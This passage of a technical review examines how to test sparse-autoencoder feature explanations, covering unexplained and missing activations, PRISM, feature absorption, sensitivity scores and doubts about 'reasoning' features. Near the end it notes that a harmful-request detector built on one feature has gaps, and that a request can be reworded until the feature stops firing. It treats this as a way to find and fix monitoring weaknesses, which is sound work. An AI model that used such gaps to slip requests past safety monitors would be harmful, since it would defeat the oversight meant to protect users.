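The maximum activation in the matrix comes from one token, while the similarity depends on all 128. For example, a segment about a city council's budget might mention a Batman film once. Feature 6610 might activate strongly on "Batman", as its explanation predicts, but the similarity would probably be low because the rest of the segment has little to do with superheroes. The activation would look unexplained until someone read the segment.

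Cropping the text around the most active token would reduce this problem. Dugan and colleagues do this when they show examples to their explainer. But a short snippet can leave out the earlier text that features like the "board" feature depend on.

Ranking the segments creates a different problem, because the ranks run from first to last however small the differences are. Suppose all six segments in a sample are about birds, with similarities between 0.56 and 0.61 and activations between 8.1 and 8.6. The explanation fits all of them, but one still has to rank last for similarity, and if it has the strongest activation, it will be in the extreme upper left. An explanation that fits none of the segments may also produce a neat diagonal. Showing the raw values next to the ranks would make both cases visible.

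A correct explanation does not have to produce a diagonal. Paulo and colleagues treat a good explanation as a way of sorting texts into activating and non-activating ones. On that view, a passage entirely about cranes need not activate a crane feature more strongly than a passage that mentions one crane. Variation in activation among texts that all fit an explanation is therefore weak evidence against it.

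Another weakness of the lower-right corner is that ConceptViz chooses segments by their activation, so the sample will rarely include texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature. One remedy would be to embed every segment in Neuronpedia's corpus once and, for each feature, read the segments closest to its explanation that don't activate it. At the price Paulo and colleagues give for embedding, $0.13 per million tokens, embedding the corpus of 4.7 million tokens would cost about 60 cents. This method would still work badly for explanations about spelling or punctuation.

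### Replacing the embedding with a reader

Dugan and colleagues keep the comparison of ranks but do without embeddings. They sort documents into groups by the feature's maximum activation, with an extra group for documents on which it is silent. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, receives the explanation and predicts which group each document came from. The score, computed from 50 documents, is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true groups. When there are no ties, the formula is

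ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. A score of 1 means that the orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For the six invented segments about cranes and birds, the differences are 4, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 5, so ρ is −0.2. Without segments A and F, the remaining four have the same order on both lists and ρ rises to 1. A single number therefore hides which texts caused the disagreement, and the matrix is still useful for finding them.

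A language model can check a text for the word "thorough" or an opening bracket, so this method can handle explanations that an embedding cannot. The "thorough" feature scored 0.892 and the bracket feature 0.866. Dugan and colleagues picked both from features that scored above 0.85, so these results do not show how the method performs on a typical feature.

When an explanation is about exact wording, a program can sometimes decide whether a text fits it. Dugan and colleagues tried this informally by asking language models to turn some of their explanations into regular expressions, which are precise search patterns. About half of these matched the activations almost perfectly. The others were too broad to varying degrees, covering texts that did not activate the feature.

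None of these comparisons can find an error unless the corpus contains a text that reveals it. Dugan and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every "Tom" in the corpus follows "Hello", the explanation "the word 'Tom'" will get a perfect score. To expose the mistake, someone would have to write a text in which "Tom" follows a different word, such as "Goodbye Tom".

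### Testing one's own text

Writing such texts is harder than it sounds. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) observed five Ph.D. students who worked on interpretability as they did this with SAEfarer, a tool for studying text classifiers. Each feature's page has activating snippets and a box for entering new text, but no machine-written explanation, so users have to form their own. Each student spent 30 minutes examining a model that classifies news articles as world, sports, business, or science and technology.

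The tool displays the most active token in each article with a few tokens on either side. Participants often asked to see the whole article because some snippets gave too little context to show what a feature represented. The missing context also interfered with testing. A snippet pasted into the test box may not produce the same activations as the original example, so the test may contradict a user's idea of the feature even when that idea is right.

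Some features were hard to reproduce with any test text, and some participants blamed the SAEs. P2 called SAEfarer "a nice tool" but said that the quality of the SAEs would limit it. Kerrigan and colleagues accept that their SAEs could be better, but also say that users need better ways to check their understanding of a feature. The study had only five participants and gives no count of successful tests, so it doesn't show how often the difficulty came from the feature, the missing context or the user's idea of the feature.

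SAEfarer also lets users switch from a feature's strongest activations to weaker ones, which can complicate the choice of test texts. The strongest activations of one feature concerned nuclear weapons, while weaker ones seemed to be about international conflict more generally, including troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq. If the explanation is "nuclear weapons", the text about troops is an unexplained activation. "International conflict" fits that text, but it also fits many articles about wars and disputes, and any that don't activate the feature become missing activations. Broadening an explanation can therefore replace unexplained activations with missing ones, and a user who tests only texts about nuclear weapons will not notice either problem.

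A safer procedure is to first confirm that the complete original text produces the recorded activation, then change one thing at a time. In the factory segment for feature 983, the user might start by replacing "plant" with "factory". If the activation disappears, it depended on "plant"; if it remains, something else in the segment is causing it.

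## Text that activates the feature but does not fit the explanation

The factory segment that activated feature 983 is an unexplained activation, because it does not fit the explanation "references to plants and plant-related topics". A single unexplained activation shows that the explanation is incomplete, but not why. The explanation may be too narrow, cover only one of several patterns, miss a spelling, or be plainly wrong. The activation may also be weak and belong to no pattern. Checking a few more texts can often help identify the cause.

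### Telling the causes apart

The invented feature with the explanation "references to birds" activated strongly on a sentence about a crane lifting a steel beam. The feature may be polysemantic, responding to both birds and building equipment, or it may respond to the word "crane". To find out, a user could change "crane" to "heron" in the sentence about the marsh and to "excavator" in the sentence about the beam. The feature is probably polysemantic if both new sentences activate it, and probably depends on the word if neither does.

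Some surface patterns are harder to spot than a repeated word. Kim and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on "freind", "adress" and "recieve". If the explainer's examples all came from personal emails, it might produce the explanation "informal messages", which would not account for an activation on a misspelling in a contract. Correcting only the spelling should make the activation disappear.

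When an explanation is too narrow, the texts it misses belong to the same broader pattern as the texts it fits. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, describe a unit that activates most strongly on times of day, durations and other measures of time. If its explanation were "times of day", a sentence about a three-hour meeting would not fit, but "units of time" would cover both kinds of text. To rule out two separate patterns, one can test other members of the broader category, such as "fortnight" or "decade". If these don't activate the unit, the broader explanation is wrong too.

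A plainly wrong explanation usually doesn't fit most of the text that strongly activates the feature, but sometimes it does. Neuronpedia explained one feature as third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that explanation did not activate the feature. He et al. found that it responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, those titles fit the wrong explanation, and a search for activations it didn't explain would not have exposed the error.

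Weak activations with no pattern are the hardest to identify, because the evidence for them is that no pattern was found. The invented bird feature had an activation of 0.6 on a sentence about a loan. If a second sample of texts with activations near 0.6 also has nothing in common, the activations are more likely to be noise. However, some of the weak "board" activations turned out on closer reading to be looser cases of the same pattern.

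### PRISM: one explanation for each cluster

An explainer that may write only one explanation has to choose between a polysemantic feature's patterns or blend them. PRISM, the method that Kopf and colleagues developed, writes five explanations instead:

1. It runs 512-token excerpts of web text through the model and averages the feature's activation over each one. From the top 1% of excerpts it takes 1,000, evenly spaced by rank.
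2. A standard algorithm called k-means sorts the excerpts' embeddings into five clusters, placing each one with the cluster whose average is nearest.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 most strongly activating excerpts in each cluster, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short explanation of what they share.

Kopf and colleagues then measure how similar the five explanations are. Low similarity suggests a polysemantic feature. OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic (having a single meaning), but it received explanations about quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles.

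To test an explanation, Gemini writes ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the activations on these with those on 1,000 control texts. The score, called AUC, is the share of pairs in which the text written to fit has the higher activation. Guessing would give about 0.5. These are the averages for about 60 neurons or SAE features per model:

| Explanations | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small SAE | Gemma 2 SAE |
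|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| OpenAI's method | 0.64 | – | – | – |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method | – | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

The best-of-five scores favor PRISM because the other methods had only one attempt. When Kopf and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL neurons explanations that belonged to other neurons, the best of five still averaged 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's single explanation. PRISM's own explanations scored 0.85, well above that, so they do contain information about the neurons. But its average explanation was no better than OpenAI's, so its advantage comes from having several explanations, at least one of which is often good.

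PRISM shows little sign of an advantage on SAE features. Its best explanations matched the alternative on GPT-2 Small and did slightly worse on Gemma 2, where the confidence intervals for both methods include 0.5. The five explanations of a Gemma feature were also more alike than those for any other model, so there may have been fewer separate patterns to find.

Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE features, but their scoring method may partly explain this result. The formula they print counts a tie as a failure, and ties at zero could be common with SAE features. Suppose a feature is active on half of the texts written to fit its explanation and on none of the controls. The formula gives 0.5, the same as guessing, while counting each tie as half a success would give 0.75.

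Another difficulty is that PRISM clusters text by meaning. If a feature responds to the word "crane", PRISM may put passages about marshes and building sites in different clusters and describe them as "wading birds" and "construction equipment". The feature would then look polysemantic even though it responds to a single word.

*Circuit Insights* instead proposes clustering texts by what caused the feature to activate. Its CircuitLens method, which works on transcoders, lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to each activation. It then calculates the similarity of each pair of texts by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that appear in either list. If two texts have four contributors each and share three, five different contributors appear in the lists, so the similarity is 0.6. The two crane sentences might then end up in the same cluster,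 because the same word caused both activations.

### When a list stops being an explanation

Putting several patterns into one sentence tends to make it vague. *Circuit Insights* gives "variety of words on variety of topics" as typical of what explainers write when they see only highlighted tokens. Every text fits that explanation, so no activation could count as unexplained. For neuron 3815, a phrase broad enough to cover quantities, personal experiences and the word "a" would also fit most of the texts on which the neuron has a low activation. Describing only the most common pattern keeps the explanation precise but leaves the other activations unexplained. CircuitLens can also lose detail, because it merges its cluster explanations into one at the end.

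A list keeps the patterns separate, but anyone can make it fit by adding an item for each unexplained activation. A list of 40 items could account for all 40 activating examples and still barely help predict whether the feature will activate on new text.

Explainers also write an explanation for almost any group of texts. When Kopf and colleagues filled PRISM's clusters with random sentences, Gemini still wrote explanations for them. The best of five explanations averaged 0.68 and the mean of all five was 0.54, close to the scores for explanations of other neurons.

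Each item therefore needs its own test on new text. If texts written to fit "indefinite articles" don't activate the neuron, that item should be removed. The gap between PRISM's best and average scores on GPT-2 XL suggests that many items would fail. The remaining items should then account for activating texts that were not used to write the list. If each new batch of examples requires new items, the list describes only the examples it was written from.

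### Features said to represent reasoning

Unexplained activations matter most when an explanation makes a large claim. For example, several research groups have reported SAE features that represent reasoning. They typically compared text in which a model works through a problem step by step with ordinary text, and chose the features whose activations differed most. But step-by-step text also contains more phrases like "wait" and "let's break this down", so this method would also select a feature that responds only to such phrases.

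Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, looked for texts that would distinguish features that respond to reasoning from features that respond to phrases typical of it. They required a genuine reasoning feature to activate more on reasoning than on other text, not to activate on other text merely because it contains those phrases, and to still activate when someone rewords the reasoning.

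They also give a theoretical reason to expect features for phrases. Suppose reasoning text adds a fixed cue of strength a along one direction, while everything else that varies between pieces of reasoning has a total strength of b, spread evenly over m other directions. A penalty of size λ on the sum of activations shrinks the value x along each direction:

z = sign(x) · max(|x| − λ/2, 0)

With a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and m = 100, the cue shrinks from 1 to 0.75. The values along the other directions are typically around 0.1, below the cutoff of 0.25, so all but about one in 80 are set to zero. Almost nothing except the cue is left, even though the cue and the rest began with equal strength. This simplified model assumes the SAE already has the right directions. It shows why an SAE might favour a cue, but it doesn't establish that real SAEs do.

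### Inserting a few tokens into ordinary text

The main experiments used Gemma 3 12B and 4B at three layers each, and a version of Llama 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at one layer. Ma and colleagues used two sets of reasoning text, one of difficult mathematics problems and one of general questions, which makes 14 combinations. Ordinary text came from the Pile. They took 1,000 samples of up to 64 tokens from each source and recorded each feature's maximum activation in each sample. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their pooled standard deviation:

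d = (mean on reasoning − mean on ordinary text) / s

The 100 highest-ranked features in each combination became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, a medium to large difference.

In the Gemma 3 models, the two sets of reasoning text shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 candidate features at the same layer. The overlap should have been larger if these features represented reasoning in general. Mathematics may involve different kinds of reasoning from general questions, but differences in typical wording would also produce a small overlap.

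For each candidate, Ma and colleagues then found the tokens with the highest average activations and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the text, or inserting short phrases. They compared 500 altered samples with 500 unaltered ones and kept the method that had the largest effect. Adding up their results for the 14 combinations gives 1,400 candidates, some of which appear more than once:

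| Effect of the inserted tokens | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each combination responded to the tokens. That range includes small effects, so it overstates how many features a few words can explain. Some effects were large, however. For Gemma 3 4B and the mathematics set, the inserted tokens had an average effect of at least 1.4 in every layer, while the difference between real reasoning and ordinary text was about 0.9.

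The tokens mattered less in other models. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, only 43% of candidates responded when the reasoning text came from general questions, and few of the effects were large. For Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 with the mathematics set, inserting tokens raised the mean activation from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 for reasoning text. The median rose only from 26.2 to 68.5, compared with 144.2 for reasoning text. A few features with very high activations may explain much of the closeness of the means.

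These results rule out the explanation "activates only on reasoning" for many candidate features, but those features could still respond to reasoning as well as to the tokens.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues ran a second test on candidates with a negligible response to the tokens, using up to 20 from each combination, 248 in all. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's most active tokens and some of its activating examples, and the model proposed what the feature responds to. It then wrote texts that contained the proposed pattern but no reasoning, as well as paraphrases of the strongest reasoning examples.

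The researchers ran every text through the model under study. For a feature whose highest activation on the reasoning samples was 100, a text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if its activation exceeded 50, and a rewritten piece of reasoning counted if its activation stayed below 5. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each had succeeded. It then judged whether the feature was a genuine reasoning feature.

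None of the 248 features passed, and Gemini's confidence was high for 236 of them. Another 117 features from Llama 3.1 8B and the two Gemma 2 models also failed. Changing how the candidates were ranked made no difference. With these additional runs, the study covers 22 combinations of model, layer, data and ranking method.

Feature 1148 activated most strongly on plans to break a problem into parts. It also activated on a description of a corporate safety manual that "categorizes" risks and "thoroughly" addresses hazards, but not on a plan to "split the big task into smaller bits". The feature seems to respond to formal vocabulary about organisation rather than to the act of dividing up a problem.

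Other counterexamples are weaker. Feature 14872 activates on phrases such as "I need to figure out", but its supposedly non-reasoning texts include simple reasoning, such as someone working out which car tyre is low or which board forms the bottom of a bookshelf. Conversely, some of the rewritten texts lack the reasoning in the originals. One of feature 1123's strongest examples describes how the writer approached a question on AI research, but the rewritten version only states facts about generative AI. The feature might not activate on it because the reasoning is missing rather than because the words are different.

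Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement, so the result of zero would be more reliable if people checked whether each text contains reasoning. Even if some cases are doubtful, the result is poor for features that researchers would have selected as the best candidates.

Ma and colleagues say that a feature could still respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning could be spread across many features. Their tests also measure what happens when a model reads a passage, which may differ from what happens when it solves a problem itself.

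In a small additional experiment, they amplified three of the top candidates in Gemma 3 12B by adding each feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. They then gave the model competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). Without amplification, it scored 26.7% on AIME and 37.9% on GPQA. These are its scores with each feature amplified:

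| Amplified feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

A fall of 24 percentage points is not minimal, although the researchers describe these changes that way in the abstract. The score of 13.6% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among GPQA's four options, and the model may often have failed to give a usable answer. The experiment is weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning, because a strong push along an unrelated direction might lower the score as much, and the researchers did not report such a comparison.

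### Whether a cue is good enough

A cue may still be useful if it normally accompanies reasoning, as Ma and colleagues largely accept. Amplifying a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often, and the model may then reconsider its answer. The feature would be a practical way to change the model's behaviour even if it represented only the word.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, breaking down the direction associated with refusing to answer in a small Qwen model. Several features contribute to it, but only one produces the opening token that carries the causal effect. A feature tied to a single word can therefore strongly affect what the model does next.

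The reply is less convincing when someone uses the feature to detect reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing the cue words from passages in which a model backtracks (abandons one approach and tries another). Features from two ordinary SAEs then found fewer than 5% of the cases, while features from their own SAE for longer stretches of text found 66%. A detector built on the ordinary features would work when models write "wait" but miss nearly all backtracking expressed in other words. Users could anticipate this failure if the explanation were something like "words that often accompany backtracking" rather than "backtracking".

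## Text that fits the explanation but does not activate the feature

The invented feature explained as "references to birds" did not activate on a sentence about sparrows and finches. This missing activation has two possible causes. The explanation may be too broad because the feature responds only to the word "crane", in which case a narrower explanation would solve the problem. Alternatively, the feature may have a gap. It might activate on herons, gulls and owls but not on sparrows, an exception that no reasonable explanation would predict. Only an explanation that lists the exceptions would then be accurate.

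### Why activating examples can't reveal a missing activation

A list of activating examples, however long, contains no text that leaves the feature inactive, so it can show that an explanation is too narrow but not that it is too broad. Scoring explanations by how many of these examples they fit also favours broader ones. If "wading birds" fits 15 of 20 examples, "birds" fits at least 15 and "text" fits all 20.

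A random sample of non-activating texts is a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "crane", but its explanation is "references to birds". If 1% of non-activating texts mention a bird, a random sample of 100 contains one such text on average, and 37% of samples contain none. The explanation would correctly exclude nearly all of the 100 texts despite being too broad. A tester needs texts about other birds to expose the mistake.

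### Near misses

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, deliberately look for such texts. They choose non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones, rather than random ones, because similar sentences are more likely to prove an explanation wrong. For the invented feature, the sentences most similar to "A crane waded through the marsh" might include one about a heron in a marsh. If the feature does not activate on that sentence, the explanation "wading birds" is wrong too.

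Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also divide the explanation into components and revise it repeatedly with a tree-based method. Components make it easier to see which part of an explanation has failed. If the components are "wading birds" and "lifting machines", a sentence about herons that doesn't activate the feature is evidence against only "wading birds". They report that both changes improved explanation quality, and that testing with close negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

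Text that fits the explanation without activating the feature doesn't show whether the explanation is wrong or the feature itself is flawed. For example, if a feature explained as "starts with S" doesn't activate on "short", an explainer can revise the explanation to "starts with S, except 'short'". The new explanation is more accurate, but few people would have wanted the feature it describes.

### Explanations in a restricted language

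Ordinary English often leaves the breadth of an explanation unclear. "Plants", for instance, could mean the word or the things. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, have the explainer write in a small formal language that separates these possibilities. It has three basic elements:

- A symbol matches an exact string, so the symbol "plant" matches only "plant".
- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "plants" and "planted".
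- A field matches anything in a category, so the field "plant" would include "fern" and "moss".

An explanation can also restrict a pattern to a context, such as politics, or join several patterns in a sequence. For example, "the last name of a politician when it follows their title" becomes a field for political titles followed by a field for last names.

The explainer's choice of element leads to a testable prediction. The strongest tokens for feature 983 were forms of "plant". If the explainer chose the lexeme, the feature should activate on a sentence about a manufacturing plant but not on one about ferns. If it chose the field, the reverse should hold. The factory segment would contradict an explanation that restricted the lexeme to a botanical context.

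Boggust and colleagues compared this language with ordinary English on 100 features per layer from SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. Explanations in the language had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two methods that write in English. They scored at least as well as the English explanations on clarity, which is low when texts written from an explanation fail to activate the feature. The scores on tests of matching known examples were similar overall, although the statistical test confirmed this for only some combinations of test and SAE.

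The language makes an explanation's breadth easier to see, but it does not ensure that the breadth is right. Boggust and colleagues' explainer still received only a feature's ten strongest examples. If all ten contained "red", "blue" or "green", it could reasonably output the field "colour", even if the feature did not activate on "purple".

### Testing a feature without an explanation

When a text written from an explanation fails to activate a feature, the explanation is an obvious suspect. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, remove that suspect by not using an explanation at all. They measure a feature's sensitivity, the share of texts resembling its activating examples that do activate it, in four steps:

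1. They run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 activating examples of the feature. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each example includes the active token and ten tokens on either side.
2. They show the examples to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new texts like them.
3. They run the new texts through the model and its SAE.
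4. They divide the number of texts that activate the feature by ten.

In early trials, GPT-4.1-mini also received a machine-written explanation of the feature. Its texts were then less likely to activate the feature than those it wrote without the explanation, apparently because some explanations were too general and imprecise. Extra information should have helped, so this is separate evidence that explanations are often too broad.

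The main analysis used an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about a million features. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 at random and kept those that had at least 15 activating examples in the 2 million tokens and still activated on at least 90% of the shortened examples. These filters left 2,061 features, so the results don't cover the other 79%, which include rare features and those that depend on earlier text. For an SAE with about 65,000 features, the filters removed 51%.

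Most of the 2,061 remaining features had high sensitivity. Of these, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a model could predict their activations well from an explanation. Among those high-scoring features, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 (1.7%) had 0.2 or less. A good interpretability score therefore usually goes with good sensitivity in this group but does not guarantee it. Across all 2,061 features, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.24.

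Ten texts give only a rough measurement. A feature that activates on 70% of suitable texts would score 0.5 or less about 15% of the time, so some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. It would score 0.2 or less only about once in 600 tries, which makes the 23 much more convincing.

### Whether the new texts really fit

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had missed the pattern. Tian and colleagues tested this by having people judge 102 texts, each alongside several activating examples of a feature with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. The judges did not know where each text came from:

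| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the feature but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

Only one of the 62 failed texts was rated "unrelated", so the failures don't seem to come from poor writing. However, the samples are small and at least one of the judges was a co-author.

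The judges could also have missed something. For instance, after reading 15 examples of Dugan and colleagues' hypothetical "Tom" feature, they might accept "Goodbye Tom" as a good match. A low sensitivity score means that the feature does not activate on texts that people would expect to activate it. This may be because the feature has a gap or because it follows a pattern too subtle for people to notice.

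### Wider SAEs have less sensitive features

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, but between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in smaller SAEs of seven designs, and still found it in the large SAEs after controlling for how often the features activate. For SAEs of a given width, sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token.

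The filters complicate the comparison because they removed more features from the widest SAEs. They also favour common features with simple patterns, so the average across all features could be quite different.

One likely reason for the decline is that wider SAEs have more specific features, which can activate in place of a general feature on some texts.

### How a specific feature replaces a general one

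*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect and traced it to the way SAEs are trained. In one case from the paper, feature 6510 in an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B activates on most tokens that start with "S", so someone reading its examples would probably explain it as "starts with S". But it does not activate on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to forms of the word "short", activates instead.

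A small example shows why training favours this. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as (0, 1). The token "sun" is then (1, 0), and "short" is (1, 1) because it also starts with S. Here are two SAEs that could represent them, with no constants added:

| SAE | Feature | Encoder row | Direction | Activation on "sun" | Activation on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
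| Without absorption | General | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Without absorption | Specific | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| With absorption | General | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| With absorption | Specific | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Both SAEs rebuild both tokens perfectly. Without absorption, the decoder rebuilds "short" as (1, 0) + (0, 1), so the activations add up to 2. With absorption, the specific feature's direction already includes "starts with S", so that feature alone gives (1, 1) and the activations add up to 1. Training penalises the sum of the activations, so it favours the SAE with absorption.

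Absorption can also be partial. Chanin and colleagues describe its degree with a number δ between 0 and 1. The general feature's encoder row becomes (1, −δ), and the specific feature's direction becomes (δ, 1). The reconstruction stays perfect for every δ, and the average penalty per token is proportional to

p₁ + p₂(2 − δ)

where p₁ is the share of tokens with only the general concept and p₂ is the share with both. If p₁ is 20% and p₂ is 5%, the value falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Training can therefore move towards full absorption in small steps, and each step reduces the penalty.

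This calculation compares SAEs written by hand, so Chanin and colleagues also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four concepts. It learned one feature per concept when the concepts occurred independently. When one concept occurred only together with a second, more general one, the feature for the general concept stopped activating when both were present. In another test, where the specific concept occurred alone 5% of the time, the general feature still activated when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

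A limit on the number of active features has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of their activations. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token. Absorption represents "short" with one feature instead of two, which frees a place for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. Tian and colleagues measured lower sensitivity under the same conditions, so absorption may explain part of that drop. Chanin and colleagues probably undercount absorption, because they count a case only if the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling.

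### Gaps with other causes

Absorption explains only some of the gaps. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied first letters in 36 SAEs for a Gemma model. Another feature had absorbed only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main feature missed, though the share was 50–71% in some of the larger TopK SAEs.

Many of the remaining gaps seem to come from the language model itself. The features for "b" and "m" often did not activate on Indonesian verbs, such as those beginning with "ber". Absorption explained 1 of 84 missed "ber" verbs and 6 of 243 missed verbs whose prefix begins with "m". The model represents the first letters of these words only weakly, so the SAE has little to detect.

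Zhang and colleagues also question the idea that a general category loses some of its members to a subcategory. In one SAE, feature 3477 is the main feature for "s" but misses 682 of the test tokens that begin with that letter. Other features absorb 486 of these, and feature 2108 alone absorbs 306. Feature 2108 responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "isStatic" and "RestController". Only 56% of its tokens begin with "s", so it overlaps with the general feature rather than representing a subcategory of it.

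The explanation "starts with S" may also be wrong for such features. In 55% of the combinations of SAE and letter, the feature activated on almost all tokens that began with the letter, but also on many others. Many of these other tokens had the letter in second place, and the "b" feature activated on "getBean" and "listBox". "Has the letter near the start" would be a better explanation, but it would not explain why the feature did not activate on the Indonesian verbs.

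### Paraphrases and narrow margins

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another reason a feature may not activate. In a TopK SAE, a small change of wording can raise a competing feature's score enough to displace a feature that was just above the cutoff, even when the evidence for the displaced feature is almost as strong as before.

They tested this by paraphrasing texts and checking which features stayed active. In SAEs for GPT-2, features nearest the cutoff disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it. For features they classed as rare, increasing k from 32 to 128 lowered the share that stayed active from 0.645 to 0.497. Quadrupling the width of the SAE made almost no difference. (Their rare features have an activation frequency of 0.5–5%, which is still much higher than the 0.051% of the Gemma feature for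 web addresses.)

These results seem to contradict those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with width and rose with the number of active features, but the two studies start from different activations. Tian and colleagues wrote texts similar to a feature's stronger examples, and allowing more active features makes it easier for the feature to activate on these texts. Huang and colleagues started from any text on which the feature was active, and allowing more active features adds many weak activations that a paraphrase can easily remove.

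A paraphrase is also a harsh test for a feature that responds to wording, because a feature for the word "plant" should stop activating when "factory" replaces it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity to such details may be the correct behavior for some features, so their figures overstate the number of real gaps.

### Changes to training

Both groups propose changes to training. Huang and colleagues add a term to the training objective. If a feature is active on the original text, the term keeps it ranked above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features on new texts by 8.83 percentage points and changed the reconstruction very little.

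Jin and colleagues instead penalise absorption by looking at many tokens together. For two features with similar directions, they square each feature's activations, add them up over a batch and take the square root, then add the two results. Suppose a batch has 100 tokens, of which 20 are like "sun" and 5 are "short", and every direction has a length of one. The specific feature's activation on "short" is then √2 when it absorbs the general one. The ordinary penalty is lower with absorption, at about 27 compared with 30 without it. The new penalty is lower without absorption, at √25 + √5, or 7.24, compared with √20 + √10, or 7.63, with it.

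Jin and colleagues report much less absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Their proof depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the absorption pairs they checked. Neither change helps someone reading feature pages for an existing SAE, which still has the gaps.

### What silence says about a harmful request

Missing activations matter most when someone takes a feature's inactivity as a sign that nothing is wrong. Tian and colleagues use the example of a feature that seems to represent harmful requests. Even if all of its activating examples are harmful, they don't show that it activates on every harmful request, so a request that doesn't activate it may still be harmful.

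The absence of activation can still be useful evidence on average. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the feature activates on 90 of them and on no harmless ones. Only ten of the 9,910 requests that don't activate the feature are harmful, or about 0.1%, compared with 1% of all requests. But the feature's activation can't distinguish those ten from the other 9,900.

The calculation also assumes that the feature activates on 90% of all harmful requests, which a sensitivity score of 0.9 does not establish. The score covers only texts that resemble the feature's examples. If those examples all concern weapons, the feature could have a perfect sensitivity score and still not activate on any request for help with fraud.

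The missed requests may also have something in common. For example, if a more specific feature absorbs requests about a particular poison, the general feature could miss nearly all of those requests, and a test set without that poison would not reveal the problem. A user could also reword a request until the feature stopped activating.

Adding the absorbing features to the detector is laborious. In one of the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues studied, each letter had about 79 of them, and the top 26 accounted for only half of the absorbed tokens. Anyone with labelled examples can instead train a linear probe, a simple classifier applied directly to the model's vector. Chanin and colleagues found that no feature in their Gemma SAEs identified first letters as well as a linear probe.

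*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) advises against basing any automated action directly on whether a feature activates. It recommends using features only to select cases for closer review, in addition to a safety filter on the model's output. The filter would still check the model's response to a harmful request that the feature missed.

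## What explanation scores measure and what they miss

Reading texts one at a time can expose a bad explanation, but an SAE may have a million features. Researchers therefore score each explanation, usually by asking a language model to predict the feature's activations from it. The score depends on the choice of texts and scorer as well as on the explanation.

### How the scores work

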